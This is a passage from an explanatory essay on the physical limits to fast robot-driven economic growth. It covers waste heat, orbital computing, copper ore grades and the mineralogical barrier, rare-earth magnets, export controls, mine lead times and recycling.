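Without any added heat, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Reaching 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, would take another 435 watts per square metre, or about 220,000 terawatts across Earth's surface. The formula leaves out effects such as extra water vapour, which traps more heat, so the power needed would actually be lower.

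The physicist Tom Murphy used this kind of calculation in *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022) to argue that energy use can't keep growing for long. If it grew 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold every century, and Earth's surface would reach boiling point in about 400 years. The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam found in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Robots that doubled their energy use every 1.2 years would reach the same increases in less than two decades. Damage to crops, ice sheets and people would start much sooner.

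Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The new heat comes only from the extra light that a dark panel absorbs. If the panel reflects 7% of sunlight and the sand beneath it reflects 35%, then where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, the panel absorbs 56 watts per square metre more than the sand did. That is 1.4 watts of extra heat for every watt of electricity. Over dark forest that reflects 12%, it is only 0.25 watts.

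A nuclear plant releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. It turns about a third of that heat into electricity, which also becomes heat when people use it, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat. A fusion plant that used steam turbines would have much the same problem. A limit of a thousand terawatts of new heat would therefore allow about 330 terawatts of nuclear electricity, or 700 terawatts from solar panels on bright sand.

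Solar power could still overheat the planet before panels covered all the land. If land reflects a quarter of sunlight on average, covering all of it with such dark panels would add about 10 watts per square metre, more than two doublings of carbon dioxide would. Panels that reflected the infrared light they couldn't use would add less. People could also brighten other surfaces. Reflecting an extra 0.6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would cancel 2 watts per square metre, but could disrupt rainfall and weather. Waste heat is therefore a less definite limit than the formula implies.

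### Computing in orbit

Computers in space could release their heat without warming the Earth, and in some orbits their solar panels would be in sunlight almost all the time. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month, with plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. Google estimated that orbital data centres could become affordable if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s.

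SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The company later said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with each tonne supplying 100 kilowatts of computing power, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually. That is nearly twice the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. At 100 tonnes per rocket, SpaceX would need 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

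The energy used for launches would not rule this out. If a rocket burned 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, the fuel would contain about 5 megajoules for each watt of computing power, which the satellites would produce in about two months. This is several times the energy payback time of Binder's solar grid on the ground, but still short enough for yearly doublings.

Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 27°C can release about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so each gigawatt of computing needs at least a square kilometre of radiator. Owners would also have to replace chips damaged by radiation, or send robots to repair them.

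Orbital computing would help robots on Earth less than it would help AI systems without bodies, because the robots would still use most of their energy on the ground to run their bodies. Avoiding the Earth's heat limit would require moving most of the robots, factories and mines into space too.

### The Sun and other stars

The Sun produces about 20 trillion times as much power as people use now. Reaching that limit would take 44 doublings of current use, 36 more than covering all the land on Earth with solar collectors would. Capturing all that power would require a shell of collectors around the Sun. At the Earth's distance, a shell as light as Binder's plastic film would weigh about two-fifths as much as the Moon. Plastic film wouldn't last long in space, so real collectors would probably have to be heavier.

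Beyond that point, growth would depend on reaching other stars, and the speed of light would make steady doubling impossible. Suppose that machines spread in every direction at a constant speed and use all the energy of every star they reach. After t years they occupy a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so the number of stars inside it is proportional to t³. The growth rate is then:

**g = 3 / t**

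Growth would fall to 2% a year after 150 years and to 0.3% after a thousand, when the next doubling would take about 260 years. Faster ships would reach more stars, but the growth rate at any given time would be the same. Eventually the machines would reach the top and bottom of the galaxy's disc and could spread only outwards, which would slow their growth further.

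## Whether metals and minerals would run short

Even solar panels that take only days to generate the energy used to make them need copper for their cables and iodine for the layer that absorbs light. The Earth's crust contains far more of most metals than people have ever used, but nearly all of it is spread thinly through ordinary rock. Miners take the richest and most accessible deposits first, so each further tonne takes more rock, equipment and energy. As a metal becomes scarcer, it therefore gets more expensive to mine, but it seldom runs out.

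Estimates of how much is left can mislead for the same reason. Reserves are deposits that miners can work at a profit today, while resources also include known or likely deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts world mine production at 23 million tonnes in 2025 and reserves at 980 million, enough for 43 years at that rate. But reserves grow when prices rise or geologists explore more, so copper needn't run out in 2068. Mining companies have added 400 million tonnes to their reserves and resources since 2005, largely by exploring around existing mines, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026).

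Exponential growth would use up these amounts much sooner. If copper mining doubled every year, it would exhaust today's reserves in about five years. Flanagan gives 1.5 billion tonnes of identified resources and another 3.5 billion that geologists expect exists but haven't found. Mining all 5 billion tonnes would take just over two years longer.

### How cost rises as ore gets poorer

Ore grade is the share of wanted metal in the rock that miners dig up. If the ore is 1% copper, a tonne of copper takes 100 tonnes of ore, and if the grade falls to 0.5%, it takes 200. The energy and equipment for mining therefore rise roughly as one over the grade:

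**Mining effort per tonne of metal = constant / ore grade**

Smelting is an exception to this rule. Mills first concentrate the ore to about 30% copper, so the smelter receives much the same material whatever the ore's grade.

Measured energy use can rise more slowly or faster than the simple rule of one over the ore grade. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals in 2015 and found that total energy per tonne, including smelting, rises as one over the grade to the power of 0.6. Halving the grade then raises energy use by about 52%, compared with 100% under the simple rule. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found in 2016 that the energy used for mining and milling alone rises faster than one over the grade, because mills have to grind poor ore more finely to free the metal. Binder uses the simple rule as a compromise.

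The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so miners now process four times as much ore for each tonne of copper. Grades are still falling. S&P Global reports that the average grade in South America, which has some of the largest mines, fell from 1.3% in 2000 to 0.7% in 2024.

### The mineralogical barrier

The cost may not keep rising gradually all the way down to ordinary rock. In ore, copper forms separate grains of minerals such as chalcopyrite, which a mill can float away from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside crystals of common minerals such as mica. Grinding can't free them, so a factory would have to break down the crystals chemically.

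The geologist Brian Skinner argued in the 1970s that every scarce metal has such a "mineralogical barrier", and that copper's lies at a grade of about 0.1%. In *Earth resources* (1979), he used figures for extracting aluminium from clay, which resembles mica, to estimate the energy needed beyond the barrier. If a rock contains 0.1% copper, all of it in mica, and mica makes up a third of the rock, then the mica contains 0.3% copper. The clay contained 15.9% aluminium, so extracting a kilogram of copper requires breaking down 53 times as much mineral as extracting a kilogram of aluminium.

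The table converts the results to kilowatt-hours of fuel energy. The last row extends the same calculation to rock that is still richer in copper than the average crust.

| Source of copper | Energy per kg (kWh) | Compared with typical ore |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ore, 0.7% copper | 34 | 1 |
| Poor ore, 0.1% | 162 | 4.7 times |
| Ordinary rock, 0.1% | 1,570 | 46 times |
| Ordinary rock, 0.01% | 15,700 | 460 times |

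Extracting copper from ordinary rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from ore of the same grade. Ordinary rock also contains less copper, which is why Binder cites an energy increase of 100 to 1,000 times. Extracting 8 kilograms of copper for one humanoid from ordinary rock would take about 125,000 kilowatt-hours, more than twice the high estimate for building a whole robot today.

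It is well established that ordinary rock holds copper inside other minerals, but the size of the jump is less certain because it depends on a long extrapolation from clay. Geologists also don't know how much copper lies just above the barrier. Skinner thought copper occurs in two groups, a small one in ores and a much larger one in ordinary rock, with little in between. *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* (Auping, 2014) reports that the best analysis of deposits, by Gerst in 2008, could not show whether there are two groups or one. Auping simulated both possibilities under sixteen demand scenarios. Grades fell more slowly with two groups, contrary to the usual view that a barrier makes affordable copper scarcer.

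### Copper in a larger economy

Binder estimates how much the copper content of ore would fall as the economy grew. He assumes that nearly all the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's buildings and equipment would take about 800 million tonnes more.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
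| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is close to the barrier, and Binder doubts that the smooth trend would hold there. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would grow tenfold in four years.

The table probably overstates the problem, because S&P Global puts the copper now in use at just over 450 million tonnes. Much of the rest of Binder's 800 million is in landfills or otherwise lost. Building nine more copies of what is in use would take about 4 billion tonnes, which is within the USGS total of 5 billion, whereas nine times Binder's figure would be 7.2 billion.

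Robot makers could afford to pay much more for copper. At the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne, 8 kilograms of copper cost $92. If the price rose tenfold, that would add less than $1,000 to the cost of Binder's $30,000 robot. The increase would affect makers of cables and transformers much more, and they can also switch to other materials most easily.

### Aluminium instead of copper

Aluminium conducts electricity 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. But aluminium has less than a third of copper's density, so the thicker wire weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers are harder to convert, because aluminium windings make them about 1.3 times as large and heavy.

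Extra motor weight matters little in a pump bolted to the floor. In a humanoid with 15 kilograms of motors, heavier ones would add 4.5 kilograms, and the robot would have to swing some of that weight in its arms and legs. In AI data centres, space is also scarce, and copper carries heat away better than its substitutes. S&P Global calls copper "non-negotiable" there and thinks manufacturers have already made many of the easy substitutions elsewhere. Mining companies, which would benefit from strong copper demand, helped fund the study, but so did Google, which would benefit from cheaper substitutes.

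Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so its supply depends mainly on electricity. Replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year would take about 11.5 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that much, at 15,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, would use about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. The option of switching to aluminium therefore roughly limits how much makers of power lines and large machines would pay for copper. If they switched, more copper would be left for robots and servers.

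### Other metals and the effect on growth

Other metals differ greatly in how quickly their ores get worse. The table uses Binder's estimates and USGS figures from 2025 and 2026.

| Metal | Years of reserves at today's rate | Mining equipment per tonne in a tenfold economy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76 | up to 1.4 times |
| Aluminium | 64 | modest increase |
| Copper | 43 | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 38 | up to about 4 times |
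| Lithium | 125 | modest increase |

Iron ore is 30 to 65% iron, so the worst deposits need only about twice as much digging as the best. Nickel is more of a problem because very little of it lies in rich deposits. Lumps of metal on the Pacific floor hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land. No company mines these lumps commercially, and international regulators haven't finished the rules for mining them.

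Binder calculates that worse mineral ores would lower the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to 0.77, which lengthens the doubling time by eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment, and a fast-growing economy uses mostly steel. Binder's figure assumes that nobody switches to cheaper materials, so it is too high for the first few doublings. It doesn't cover growth beyond the barrier, where copper could take hundreds of times more energy to extract.

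Binder's solar design would run short of some elements earlier. Today's reserves of caesium would be enough for about 60 terawatts and those of iodine for 70, both less than two doublings from current energy use. Reserves of tin would be enough for 480 terawatts, nickel for 540 and copper for 1,100. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and should be able to design panels without caesium. Binder says copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land, but that is true only if miners also find and extract nearly all the undiscovered copper.

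### What a billion robots would need

S&P Global estimates that a humanoid robot typically contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper, nearly half of it in the motors. Its share of the data centre that runs its AI may contain more. Data centres generally use 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt, though Chinese AI data centres use 47 because they have more backup equipment. At 30 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, a robot whose AI draws 0.4 kilowatts needs another 12 to 16 kilograms.

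Most humanoids also need strong, light magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a family of 17 similar metals. Metalnomist's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Signal New Rare Earth Demand From Factory Automation* (2026) cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms of magnets per robot. The table assumes each robot has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, the size in Figure's robot, and compares the total capacity with world battery demand. That demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

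| Material | Per robot | One billion robots | Years of present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper in the body | 4–8 kg | 4–8 million tonnes | 0.2–0.3 |
| Copper in data centres | 12–16 kg | 12–16 million tonnes | 0.5–0.7 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3.5–4 kg | 3.5–4 million tonnes | over 10 |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 TWh | 1.5 |

The magnet comparison comes from Ryan Castilloux, head of the research firm Adamas Intelligence. The investment newsletter Katusa Research quotes his estimate that 10 billion robots would need over 100 times the world's yearly magnet output. By that measure, magnet supply would limit the building of a billion robots far more than copper or battery supply would.

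The copper figures depend on how much computing a robot needs. If human-level work took 100 PFLOP/s instead of 1, the data centres for a billion robots would need 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes of copper, more than the world's reserves.

Rare earths aren't especially rare. Reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, and miners produced about 390,000 tonnes in 2024. Dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps magnets strong at high temperatures, would be harder to supply. It makes up 2 to 4% of the magnets that contain it, and a billion robots might need 70,000 to 160,000 tonnes. Binder estimates that getting this much could mean mining 50 to 100 times that weight of rare earths and storing or discarding the surplus. The total would be 3.5 to 16 million tonnes, which is 9 to 41 years of production at the 2024 rate but less than a fifth of reserves.

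Robot makers could use fewer rare-earth magnets, though the alternatives are worse. Magnets made from ferrite, an iron compound, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* projects that makers of industrial robots will build 15% more robots in 2026 but use only 9% more magnet material, or about 5% less per robot.

Chips, by contrast, need small amounts of very pure materials. Gallium, used in some power and communications chips, is twice as common in the crust as lead. But Skinner explained that it almost never forms its own minerals, because its atoms are almost the same size as aluminium's and fit into aluminium minerals. Refiners recover gallium mainly while producing aluminium or zinc. A higher gallium price therefore does little to increase supply, although an economy that made ten times as much aluminium could also recover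 ten times as much gallium.

### Export controls and slow mines

These geological limits are years or several doublings away, but political restrictions on exports have already stopped production at some factories. China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, according to the IEA. In April 2025 its government restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, and some carmakers elsewhere had to cut or temporarily halt production. The IEA reports that gallium, dysprosium and terbium (another magnet metal) have since cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

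China announced much wider rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The extension runs until 10 January and also covers lithium battery technology (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). China has also suspended until 27 January 2027 a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still forbids sales to military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Companies can hardly plan new robot factories when an extension lasts only two months.

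Other countries could build their own supply of rare earths fairly cheaply. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost $60 billion over ten years, and that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. But factories outside China are on course to turn only about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year into metals, alloys and magnets by 2035. If rare earths make up 30% of a magnet's weight, that is enough for 15 to 17 million humanoids a year, with nothing left for cars or wind turbines. Keeping a billion robots in service would take 100 million new ones a year. Chinese manufacturers would not face this shortage, so export controls might affect where robot numbers grow more than the worldwide total.

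A war can also interrupt supplies that nobody intended to restrict. The 2026 conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted shipments of sulphur and of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Refiners need sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, to process copper, lithium, nickel and rare earths. For some minerals, acid became the largest production cost, ahead of energy.

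S&P Global finds that turning an identified copper deposit into a working mine typically takes 15 to 20 years. In the United States, it says, a company spends two to three years getting a complete plan accepted, five to seven on environmental review and permits, and three to eight on construction. Even if robots finished construction in six months, planning, review and permits would still take seven to ten years. Expanding existing mines is usually quicker and could provide 48% of the new supply that companies are planning.

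Mines can also be shut down after they get a permit. The mining company First Quantum invested $11 billion in Cobre Panama, which became one of the world's fifteen largest copper mines. In 2023, after mass protests, Panama's Supreme Court ruled the mine's contract unconstitutional. The mine was still closed in January 2026.

Because of these delays, forecasters expect copper to be in short supply even without a robot boom. The IEA projects that mines will supply 25% less than the world needs in 2035, and S&P Global projects a shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040. Such shortfalls would raise the price until some buyers used less copper or switched to aluminium. Both forecasts assume growth of a few per cent a year. Doubling copper output in one year would mean adding 23 million tonnes, while the industry has added about 7 million since 2010.

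### Recycling and waste

Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, argue that the main limits are the loss of metals in use, the enormous amounts of energy needed to collect scattered atoms again, and pollution, which would do serious harm before the ore ran out. Pueyo applies this argument to intelligent machines. They depend on scarce elements that become harder to get, unlike human bodies, which consist of common elements that nature recycles. Machines could therefore become expensive, and people might keep some of their jobs because they need less energy than machines do.

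Recycling losses are large today. According to S&P Global, about half the copper in discarded products returns to use. At that rate, only an eighth of the original metal would remain after three product lifetimes. Average recycling rates for the main energy minerals are about 10%, and the IEA expects them to reach nearly 20% by 2040.

Copper losses from robots' bodies would be manageable. A constant population of a billion robots, each with 8 kilograms of copper and a ten-year life, would need 800,000 tonnes a year for replacements. If half came from old robots, mines would have to supply 400,000 tonnes, less than 2% of what they produce now. Binder's solar grid would need much more new copper, because it lasts only one year. At 1,000 terawatts, it would contain 884 million tonnes of copper. Losing just 5% at each replacement would require 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice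 today's mine output.

Recycling helps far less while the robot population is growing quickly. If it doubles every year and robots last ten years, even perfect recycling would supply only 0.1% of the metal for new robots.

The usual reply is that enough energy can overcome any shortage of minerals, since the atoms remain on Earth. Pueyo accepts this for a civilisation with extremely advanced technology. Skinner's figures suggest that extracting 23 million tonnes of copper a year from ordinary rock, at 15,700 kilowatt-hours a kilogram, would use 41 terawatts, more than twice the world's present energy use. An economy with 1,000 terawatts could do it with 4% of its supply. The reply therefore holds for an economy that has already grown very large, but an economy in the early stages of that growth could not rely on ordinary rock for its copper.

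Even with plenty of energy, mining poorer ore would produce more waste. Copper mines now dig up about 1.8 tonnes of waste rock for every tonne of ore. Producing 23 million tonnes of copper a year from 0.5% ore therefore means moving about 13 billion tonnes of rock. At the same ratio, producing ten times as much copper from 0.15% ore would mean moving about 430 billion tonnes a year, 33 times the current amount. Robots could refill the pits and treat the polluted water, but mine owners would have little reason to pay for this unless governments required it.
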